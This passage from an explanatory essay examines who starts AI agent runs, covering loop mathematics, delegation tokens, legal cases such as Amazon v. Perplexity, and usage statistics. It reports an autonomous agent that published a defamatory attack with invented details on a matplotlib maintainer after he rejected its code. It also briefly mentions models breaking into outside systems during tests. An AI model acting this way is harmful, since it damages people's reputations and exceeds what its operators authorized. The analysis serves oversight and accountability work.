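         6  Supplier: issue a credit note for $230
            7  Supplier's stock agent: look for the missing boxes
            8  Firm: pay the remaining $2,070
               9  Supplier: send a receipt
                  10  Firm: file the receipt
```

The clerk started run 1, and earlier runs started the other nine. The stock agent in run 7 started without anyone sending it a message, because it starts whenever a new credit note appears in the supplier's files.

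The clerk started the whole chain but has no authority over the supplier's software. The supplier's management authorized the software's five runs through a standing instruction to deal with customers' queries. Because different people started and authorized those runs, a record with room for only one name will leave out one of them.

### How quickly the runs add up

Let R be the average number of further runs each run starts. In the dispute, runs 1, 3 and 6 started two each, runs 5, 8 and 9 started one each, and the other four started none. The ten runs therefore started nine further runs, so R is 0.9.

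Over many requests, each request leads to one first run, an average of R runs that the first one starts, R × R that those start, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

which is the formula for Turing's atomic pile again. If a person starts each chain, people start one run out of every 1 / (1 − R), so their share is 1 − R.

| R | Average runs per request | Share that people start | Requests that start no further run |
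|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 37% |

The last column assumes that the number of further runs follows a Poisson distribution. Its values barely change from the first row to the last, although the average total grows twentyfold. When R is 0.95, more than half of all requests lead to only one or two runs, and a few very long chains raise the average to 20. Someone who watched only a handful of requests would probably underestimate how much work requests cause on average.

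Small changes in R matter most when it is close to 1. Raising R from 0.95 to 0.99 takes only four extra runs for every 100, which an occasional confirmation email could trigger, but it multiplies the total by five.

If R is 1 or more, the average total has no limit, though some chains still end by chance. If R is 1.2, about 69% of chains die out and 31% keep growing until something stops them. A developer who tested such a system with five requests would have about a 15% chance of seeing all five end normally.

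The formula assumes that people start every chain and that R stays constant. Clocks also start chains, so people's share is at most 1 − R. If clocks started half of the chains, the share would be half as large. R also tends to fall during a dispute, because each message usually leaves less to settle. But if the firm's assistant answered the receipt with thanks, and the supplier's assistant acknowledged the thanks, the two could go on indefinitely, with each run starting exactly one more.

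### Old remedies for loops

Email programs had this problem long before language models. If two people on vacation both have automatic replies switched on, each reply can set off another. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 3834, gives rules for preventing such loops. Moore was also concerned about "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message causes several, each of which triggers the same fault. If every message causes two more, a single message leads to 1,024 in the tenth round.

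The main remedy is a label, a line called Auto-Submitted at the top of an email. Its value is "auto-generated" if a scheduled job or similar process produced the message, and "auto-replied" if a program wrote it in response to another message. People's own messages normally have no such line, though they can carry the value "no". An automatic responder should not answer a message labeled with any value except "no". A vacation program should also wait about seven days before it sends the same notice to the same person again, so that even if a faulty program drops the labels, the two vacation programs will exchange only about one notice each per week.

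The label works only if senders use it honestly. Moore acknowledged that return addresses are easy to forge, so the rules can limit the damage from attacks but can't prevent every attack.

The problem with AI assistants is different, because the rule would also block useful conversations. The supplier's request for proof in run 3 is an automatic reply, so under the rule the firm's assistant should not answer it, and the firm would never get its $230. It is also unclear how to label run 1's email, which the clerk asked for but didn't write or send. An earlier draft from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, had another value, "inter-application", for programs that write to each other. It came with a count that rose during the exchange, so the recipient could tell when to stop. Moore's version left this out.

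Databases can loop too, because many let users write rules of the form "when this happens, if this condition holds, do that". *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* (Lee and Ling, 1999) gives an example with two rules. One raises an employee's salary whenever their allowance goes up, and the other raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary goes up. A single raise for someone in that department would then trigger further raises without end.

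In the early 1990s, Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein developed a test for whether rules that trigger one another will always finish. An engineer draws an arrow from each rule to every rule it could trigger. If the arrows form no loop, the rules always finish. If they do, the rules may or may not finish, and no general procedure can decide which for every set of rules.

Lee and Ling's method recognizes some loops that must end. Under one of their rules, when a table receives a pair (X, Y) in which X is 1, the database inserts the pair (Y, 0). The rule fails the arrow test because it can trigger itself. If someone inserts (1, 1), the database adds (1, 0), then (0, 0), and stops because X is no longer 1. No other starting pair makes the loop last longer.

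The firm could use a similar method to make negotiations end. If the harness sends a counteroffer only when it narrows the gap between the two sides by at least $10, a $230 dispute can take at most 23 counteroffers. The condition has to be in ordinary code, because nobody can reliably predict from a language model's weights which messages it will send. An engineer who diagrams an AI agent has to draw an arrow to everything the agent's tools can reach, and most such diagrams will contain loops.

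Cloud companies instead count the rounds in a loop. Amazon's Lambda service runs a small program each time an event arrives, and a mistake can send the program's output back to it as its next input. AWS (2023), Amazon's cloud business, introduced a detector that normally stops such a loop after 16 rounds. AWS explains that each event carries the count in a header, and supported software adds one to the count whenever it passes an event on. AWS (2026) has since extended the detector to all its commercial regions. Customers can turn the detector off if they want a loop, for example to fetch a long list one page at a time.

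A count that travels with each message limits how long a chain of runs can get, but not how many runs each one can start. If every run started two more, 65,535 runs could take place before every branch reached a count of 16. A shared budget limits the total. Suppose the clerk's request comes with permission for 20 runs, and each run divides whatever is left among the runs it starts. The whole tree then can't exceed 20 runs, however it branches.

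The code-hosting site GitHub checks whose authority a program used before letting it start another. Projects there can set up *workflows*, automatic jobs such as testing new code. Each workflow gets a temporary credential. If a job uses this credential to add code, GitHub does not start another workflow, even if the project normally tests all new code. Workflows can still start others through two kinds of event meant for that purpose. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request, GitHub prepares the resulting runs but holds them until someone with permission to change the project approves them, which lets a person stop a chain that could become a loop.

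The guard fails if a programmer gives the workflow a personal credential. GitHub then treats the workflow's changes as that person's own, so the workflow can trigger itself endlessly.

### How the originator gets lost

A personal credential hides the originator as well as the loop. The firm may have the same problem if its assistant, the clerk and the owner all use the accounts department's login. The supplier's records would then show the same name whether a person or a program sent a message.

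Instructions also change as they pass from run to run. The clerk asked the assistant to query an invoice. By run 4, a subagent at the supplier might have the task "check whether this customer is making a false claim", which the clerk never suggested. Lewis points out that agents follow instructions from their users, from attackers and from earlier versions of themselves. All of these instructions reach the model as text, which may not show where they came from.

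Sometimes there is no single originator. If the clerk and the owner have each asked about a different invoice, the assistant may put both queries in one email to save time. The supplier's next run then has two originators, and a record that allows only one will be wrong about one of the queries. In other cases the record has been lost. The harness may have cut the start of a long history to make room, or the firm may delete its logs after 30 days and receive a complaint on the 40th.

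The chance of losing the originator's name grows with each handover. There are six handovers between the clerk's run and run 10. If each one preserves the name 95% of the time, someone who starts from run 10 can trace it back to the clerk only 74% of the time.

When AI systems call each other, outsiders usually see only the last run. Lewis describes an agent called Tom that wrote Wikipedia articles until the site blocked it. By Tom's own account, the editors wanted to know whether a human was behind it and, if so, who. They could not find this out from the edits alone.

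### Records that pass from run to run

The harness can keep the originator's name in a signed record, separate from the text that the model reads and rewrites. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) proposed building such records on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Their design uses three tokens, which are small, digitally signed pieces of data. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a *delegation token*, records that the user has authorized the agent and within what limits.

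For run 2 in the dispute, the record might contain the following.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| On behalf of | The clerk |
| Acting now | The delivery-search subagent |
| Started by | The invoice assistant, in run 1 |
| May do | Read the delivery records for invoice 1063 |
| Expires | 5:00 today |

If anyone changes an entry, the signature no longer matches. The agent identifier matters as well as the clerk's name because, if the subagent turns out to be faulty, the firm can find everything it did and block it without blocking the clerk.

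A 2020 extension of OAuth for exchanging tokens can already record the party now acting and, nested inside that record, the parties that acted before. But the earlier parties are listed only for information and don't affect whether a system allows access. IETF drafts go further. One adds the AI agent's identity to the step where a user grants permission. Another describes "transaction tokens", short-lived records that carry the user's identity and the details of the original request through a chain of programs within one organization.

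Google DeepMind researchers Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero deal with longer chains in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They suggest tokens that an agent can restrict further before passing them on, so a subagent allowed to read only one invoice can't give its own subagent access to all of them. They also want each agent to check the work it delegated and send a signed report back up the chain. The clerk's assistant would then have evidence about runs it did not start directly.

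Such records work only where both sides use them. The supplier must be able to check the firm's signatures. The firm may not want to reveal the clerk's name, but a code that it can match to a person if there is a complaint would be enough. Even a complete record shows who passed on an instruction, but not whether it still meant what the originator intended. If an agent gets an idea from a Moltbook post, there may be no token, because nobody delegated anything.

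### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An episode in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out who started something. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a chart-drawing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, belonging to an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster. Willison (2026) notes that the change responded to a task labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers had reserved the task to help new programmers learn, and that they required every contribution to involve a person who understood the code. He closed the request. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

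The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post about Shambaugh, after searching his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looking up personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and, by his account, presented invented details as facts. The agent soon apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

After the post appeared, about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica ran an article about the episode with false quotations from Shambaugh, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Because a reporter chose to write the article, anyone drawing the tree of runs would begin a new tree there, even though the agent's post caused the article.

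At first nobody could tell who operated the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, so no company could identify the operator or switch the agent off. Shambaugh studied its public activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. The regular activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have sent the agent a message during those hours.

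The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog often about its work, and to set and manage its own timed reminders for almost all of this. The operator described the supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

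The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but "did" is probably a slip for "did not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it "you should act more professional" and left it running. It ran for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology that began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

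The operator also published the file that described the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" if it was right, and "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. A person may have written the instructions that led to the attack, or the agent may have written some of them in an earlier run.

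Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. He favored the first explanation partly because the agent did its research quickly and published an apology, which a person out to cause trouble would have had little reason to do. But the operator is anonymous and had a motive to play down their own part, and nobody outside has seen the agent's full logs. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more skeptical of such agents in general, and notes that people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook.

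If the operator's account is true, the agent probably set the timing of the run that produced the attack, because it managed its own reminders. It is less clear who set the run's purpose, since the operator had asked for replies and blog posts, and the agent chose to make one of them an attack. Shambaugh's rejection prompted the attack, but the chain began with the operator, who had set up the agent and then told it to stop asking.

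If GitHub had required a delegation token, it could have used the token to find that person within minutes. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that require platforms to enforce this. He had to ask publicly for the operator to come forward, and he still doesn't know the operator's name.

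## Whom does the law treat as having acted?

Identifying the person behind a run doesn't settle whom the law treats as having acted. If a clerk's request leads an AI assistant to place an order, the buyer could be the clerk, the clerk's firm, the company that runs the model, or nobody. Signed records of delegation can show who passed on which instruction, but a court still needs a rule for deciding from those facts who acted. Several such rules already exist, and they differ in how much weight they give to who started the machine.

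### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means used independently "to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances", wholly or partly without review or action by an individual.

This definition covers both initiating and responding, so it includes a program that places orders on a schedule and one that only answers other people's orders. Qualifying depends on whether a person reviews the program's work, so even a run that a person starts can qualify. If the clerk types "reorder boxes" and the assistant chooses the supplier and accepts the price, nobody has reviewed the choice or the price.

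Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. Suppose the firm's assistant starts itself at 3:00 a.m., detects that boxes are running low, and accepts an offer of 50 boxes for $2,300 from the supplier's sales program. The firm can't escape the contract just because everyone was asleep. The Act lets people cancel only some mistakes that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's program. If the firm's own assistant orders 500 boxes by mistake, the firm has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

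The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and make that person generally responsible for the results. They also say the program can initiate dealings without further attention once someone has activated it. A tool in this legal sense can therefore act without being called each time. The term distinguishes the program from a person, who can owe money and appear in court, and does not imply that the program waits to be called.

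### Amazon v. Perplexity

It is fairly easy to say who is using a tool when a firm runs its own software, but harder when a customer gives the order and an AI company's computers work out how to carry it out. A US appeals court faced that problem in 2026, in a dispute over Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its optional "Assistant" can shop on websites for the user.

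Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and chose not to send a *user-agent string* (a label that identifies browsing software) that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that browsers and privacy tools also routinely leave out identifying labels. After a cease-and-desist letter and technical blocks failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

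An earlier case seemed to help Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out another company even though users had willingly given that company their passwords. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, although she considered the question close. Two appeals judges suspended the order the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

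At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested one way to see the case, which Stockopedia quotes: "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. On August 4, Tung and the two other judges on the panel rejected that picture and lifted the injunction. They relied on how the product works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out in detail. In outline:

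1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something.
2. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back an instruction for the next operation on the page.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, and the cycle repeats.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps in the agent loop and the user's computer carries them out, so Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer.

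The judges found that Perplexity didn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers. They then asked whether Perplexity accessed those servers by using the Assistant as its tool. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

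But more than one person can act through a tool. Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers actively directed it through password-protected parts of the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in the user's address, and argued that any intent to reach the checkout page was the user's. The comparison is weak, because filling in an address involves far less choice than finding a product and navigating a store.

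The court's answer depended more on the meaning of "access". In 2021, the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one, and the panel reasoned that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not entering. In terms of Tung's analogy, the user kept the key and Perplexity gave directions over the phone. The judges also applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favor of the accused. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity get in. That is a good reason to read a hacking law narrowly, but it doesn't show that the user controlled what the Assistant did.

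The California claim failed for the same reason. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), the judges also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak, partly because customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a worse shopping experience.

In Amazon's case against Perplexity over its AI shopping agent, the court considered two statutes and decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It declined to rule on torts, which are civil wrongs such as trespass, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar traffic from such agents.

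On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. Amazon argued in its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on September 10.

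Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. This could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on the servers' behavior. If they contacted Amazon directly, the court's first finding would no longer hold.

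Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. A popup told customers that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. This follows naturally from the August ruling, because the court treated the user as the one entering the store, and the user is also the one who agreed to its terms. This may be bad for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks what claims Amazon could now bring against them.

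### Would a scheduled run in the cloud be the user's act?

Comet's Assistant worked on the user's own computer when the user asked it to. Many newer assistants differ on both points. An OpenAI dot, for example, has its own cloud computer and can work while its user is asleep.

| What starts the run | What contacts the store | Whose access is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user's browser | Probably the user's, under the August ruling |
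| A schedule that the user set | The user's browser | Undecided, but the first finding would still apply |
| The user's request | The provider's servers | Open |
| A schedule that the user set | The provider's servers | Open, and furthest from the Comet case |

The court's reasoning depends more on which computer contacts Amazon than on what starts the agent. If the agent ran on a schedule, the user would still have set that schedule, and a browser on the user's machine would still contact Amazon. But if the provider's servers contacted Amazon, the provider could no longer argue that none of its computers had. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a server-based design may get a different result.

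What triggers the system could also matter. The opinion describes the Assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and the servers' instructions (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). A standing instruction such as "buy coffee when it's cheap" gives much less direction than a request for a particular bag. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) says the court expressly left open whether more control by the developer would change the answer. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do and to treat the provider as the actor beyond some "undefined and currently invisible line".

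Copyright law offers precedents on both sides. Goldman mentions the 2008 Cablevision case, in which a cable company recorded programs for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. They could also pick a program in advance, so the copying might start hours later, much as a scheduled AI run does.

In 2014 the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case about Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television from thousands of tiny antennas. Aereo's system was close to call-only, since it did nothing until a subscriber chose a program. The Court still held that Aereo itself performed the programs, because the service was otherwise so similar to cable television. Neither case interprets the hacking law, but together they show that a customer's request doesn't always make the customer the actor.

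It is also possible that nobody acted in the sense the hacking law requires. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Techdirt reports a general view that neither company had probably violated the law, partly because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. If the software is not a person and no person intended the entry, the law may not apply to anyone. Robert Morris was convicted under the same law over a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, but he had released that program on purpose.

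### Is a fetch at a user's request a crawl?

In 1994, the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that website owners post a file called robots.txt, listing the pages that *crawlers*, programs that move through the web from link to link, should leave alone. The internet standard based on his proposal, published in 2022, applies to "automatic clients known as crawlers", and compliance is voluntary. Koster exempted ordinary browsers because a human operates them and they don't automatically retrieve linked pages.

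An AI assistant may meet the first condition but not the second. If a user asks it to summarize one named page, it does roughly what a browser does. But if the user asks for the best hotel in Lisbon, the assistant may search, choose a dozen pages and follow links from them, and the user may never see those pages.

AI companies have differed on whether a fetch requested by a user counts as that person's visit or as an automatic one. In 2025 Google and Perplexity told website owners that such fetches generally ignore robots.txt, and in December OpenAI changed its guidance to say that robots.txt rules may not apply to them. Anthropic let owners use robots.txt to block both its crawlers and the fetches made for its users.

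The dispute became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, tested Perplexity. Cloudflare set up new websites, barred all automatic visitors in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the sites, and Perplexity returned details of their content. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared software, it received further requests that appeared to come from an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler, and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic.

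Perplexity's argument is reasonable for a single page, because the user could have opened the page by hand. But robots.txt was partly a way to limit the load on websites, and a person's request doesn't limit the load if software decides how many pages to fetch. Owners who rely on advertising also lose ad views when only software reads the page. The argument is weaker still for scheduled tasks. If a user asks an assistant once to check a page every hour, the assistant fetches it 720 times in a 30-day month. A person asked for these fetches, but to the website's owner they look very much like a crawler's visits.

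### Weapons that a person activates

The US Defense Department classifies a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous by whether an operator selects its targets, regardless of whether a human activated it. Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

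A person can activate either a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, so the difference is who chooses the target. If an operator picks out a ship and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if nobody can steer or recall it after launch. If the operator launches a drone over an area and the drone's software chooses which radar to attack, the drone is autonomous. It is still autonomous if the operator can watch and override it, as long as it can attack without further input.

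People remain responsible even when a weapon is called autonomous. Under the directive, those who authorize, direct or operate such weapons must follow the law of war, and the weapons' design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions such as some supervised defenses against incoming missiles. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or seek further input.

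The directive doesn't apply to office software, but its distinction is easy to apply there. Suppose the clerk picks five invoices on Monday evening and the assistant pays only those at 7:00 on Tuesday. A clock starts the run, but the clerk has chosen every payment, so the assistant resembles the semi-autonomous missile. Suppose instead that the clerk types "pay whatever looks urgent" and watches the screen. The clerk has started the run and could stop it, but the assistant chooses the payments, as the drone chooses its radar target.

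## How much AI activity do people start?

Measuring how much AI activity people start requires deciding whether to count runs or the actions within them. For example, a clerk who types "pay whatever looks urgent" starts one run, but the assistant may make thirty payments during it.

### One deployment, four answers

Suppose a firm's assistant has a heartbeat every 30 minutes, and people also type two requests a day. Each of the 48 heartbeat runs makes 20 *tool calls*, and each typed request leads to 5. (A tool call is one action that the harness carries out at the model's request, such as opening a file. It is different from a call to the model.)

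| What we count | Total in a day | Started by people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Tool calls | 970 | 10 | 1% |
| Calls to the model | 1,020 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Runs, including those under a standing instruction | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The third row assumes one model call for each tool call, plus a final one to end the run. Only the first model call in each typed run comes directly from a person. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, divides steps the same way, labeling the first step of a request "user-initiated" and later ones "tool-initiated". The last row is 100% because somebody set up the heartbeat.

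The shares also depend on how much work each run involves. If each heartbeat finds nothing to do and stops after one tool call, while the two typed requests take 40 tool calls each, people start 4% of the runs but 80 of the 128 tool calls, or 63%.

Counting single actions usually makes AI's share of activity look large, because software works quickly. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that agents on one computing cluster issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. If one agent and one person worked at those rates for the same length of time, the agent would issue 95% of the commands, even if the person had started the agent.

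Counting tokens exaggerates the difference further, because the harness usually resends the whole history with each call. If every call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a run of 5 calls processes 15,000 tokens and a run of 20 calls processes 210,000, so a run four times as long uses 14 times as many tokens. PPC Land's *agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as zapier traffic drops* reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, used nearly five times as many tokens as human users. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are text the model had already processed.

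Token counts also don't show whether an agent was started by a person or on a schedule. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's own staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63% at outside organizations and 16.5% for individuals. Those figures show how far people have moved from chatbots to agents, but a person may still have typed the request behind every one of those tokens.

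### Records that include the trigger

The most direct evidence comes from companies that record what started each piece of work. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the technology company Ant Group, analyzes a two-week sample from a large platform for general-purpose agents. The sample covers 11.7 million requests to models, grouped into 1.42 million tasks, each of which is roughly a run. Users triggered 64% of the tasks, and automated activation triggered the other 36%.

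Automated tasks were usually lighter. Half of the tasks of each kind needed no more than two requests, but the largest 1% of user-triggered tasks needed at least 39, compared with 16 for automated ones. The median user-triggered task lasted 21.1 seconds, compared with 7.6 seconds for the median automated task. Sessions with only user-triggered tasks accounted for 61% of all requests. Some other sessions mixed the two kinds, so the total share of requests from tasks started by people was probably somewhat higher.

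These shares could change quickly even if people kept starting the same number of tasks. Of the automated tasks that repeated, 88% belonged to groups that typically ran at least once every 30 minutes. If the owners of the automated jobs halved the intervals between runs, the number of automated tasks would double, and people's share of all tasks would fall from 64% to 47%. Zheng and colleagues point out that their categories describe how a task begins, not how independently the agent works afterward. Their figures come from one platform, and others may differ a good deal.

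GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on code in GitHub's data centers. *AgentLogs* (2026) examined its sessions from May 2025 to September 2026 and found a recorded trigger for 99.9% of them.

| What started the session | Share |
|---|---|
| A comment, review or similar request on a pull request | 49.5% |
| A prompt that a developer entered | 19.2% |
| An issue that someone assigned to Copilot | 18.0% |
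| GitHub's programming interface, Copilot chat or a connected app such as Slack | 10.8% |
| A failed automatic workflow | 1.9% |
| A security, quality or coverage alert | 0.3% |
| Rare triggers, such as a schedule | 0.1% |

The first three rows add up to about 87% and seem to be started by people, although a program can also post a comment or assign an issue. The last three add up to about 2% and seem to be started by programs. The 10.8% in between could be either, because both people and programs can send requests for help in Slack.

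In about two weeks from late November, 35,080 sessions in this log began with a request for a code review, a type that was rare at other times. *AgentLogs* suggests that GitHub only briefly recorded such reviews as agent sessions. A change in how sessions are recorded can therefore shift the shares as much as a change in behavior.

The share of runs that people start also depends on whether a subagent's work counts as a separate run. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), Claude Code delegates at least one task to a subagent in 48% of sessions. When a developer's request leads to three subagents, the developer has started one run out of four if each subagent counts as a run, or the only run if the whole session counts as one.

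### Anthropic's usage studies

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls from programs that use Anthropic's models, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. This figure measures human involvement, not the share of activity that people start. Anthropic's model Claude judged each call from the surrounding text. When researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right if it found no human, but it sometimes counted a human who wasn't taking part, for example when a program was checking a message that a user had written. The true share of calls with a human involved is therefore probably below 73%.

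A person can take part in a run without starting it, as when a clock starts the invoice assistant at 7:00 and the owner approves a payment at 9:00. A clerk who types a request and goes home has started a run but takes no further part in it. Human involvement was less common in complex work, at 67% of tool calls compared with 87% for the simplest tasks, perhaps only because long jobs contain more steps than anyone wants to approve.

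The sample included machine-initiated work, such as automated checks of a system's health during heartbeats. But Anthropic has no reliable way to link requests from its customers' programs into sessions, so it can't reliably tell whether a tool call at 2:10 a.m. belongs to a job that a person started at midnight or one that started automatically at 2:00. Sampling tool calls also gives long runs more weight. In the deployment with 48 heartbeats, 99% of randomly chosen tool calls would come from heartbeat runs.

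The same study has better information about Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. It measured each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the fall of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Experienced users let Claude act without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%.

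These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types the requests. They measure how long people let a run continue, not how many runs start without a person. Turn lengths could double while the share of runs that people start stayed the same.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. All of them were interactive, so the study doesn't measure what share of AI activity people start. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average. In 2% of sessions the average was over 100, and in about one session in 2,300 it was over 500. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

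The study left out "headless" use, in which Claude Code carries out a single prompt without a conversation, and use through developers' own software. In much of this use, Claude Code is built into automated tools. Anthropic calls the non-interactive use it excluded "a substantial share of activity", and it would include most machine-initiated runs.

Counts of automated code contributions don't show how much AI activity people start, either. The same study cites a survey of 128,000 public code projects that detected coding agents in 16–23% of them by the end of October 2025, and a follow-up that found more than twice that rate in newer projects. The researchers looked for traces such as an agent's name on a change, but an agent leaves the same traces whether a developer requested the change or a nightly job triggered it.

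### Inferring the trigger from posting times

When nobody has published what triggered an AI system's activity, researchers can try to infer it from timing. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) did this with 226,938 posts from the first two weeks of the social network Moltbook. Agents typically checked the site on a timer, called a heartbeat, set to four hours or more, so Li expected them to post at regular intervals when nobody was directing them and irregularly when people were prompting them.

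The measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours, but their standard deviation is 6 hours, so the score is 1.5. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

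Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between. Regular accounts therefore made up 2.7% of all accounts and irregular ones 9.6%, while 82% had no score.

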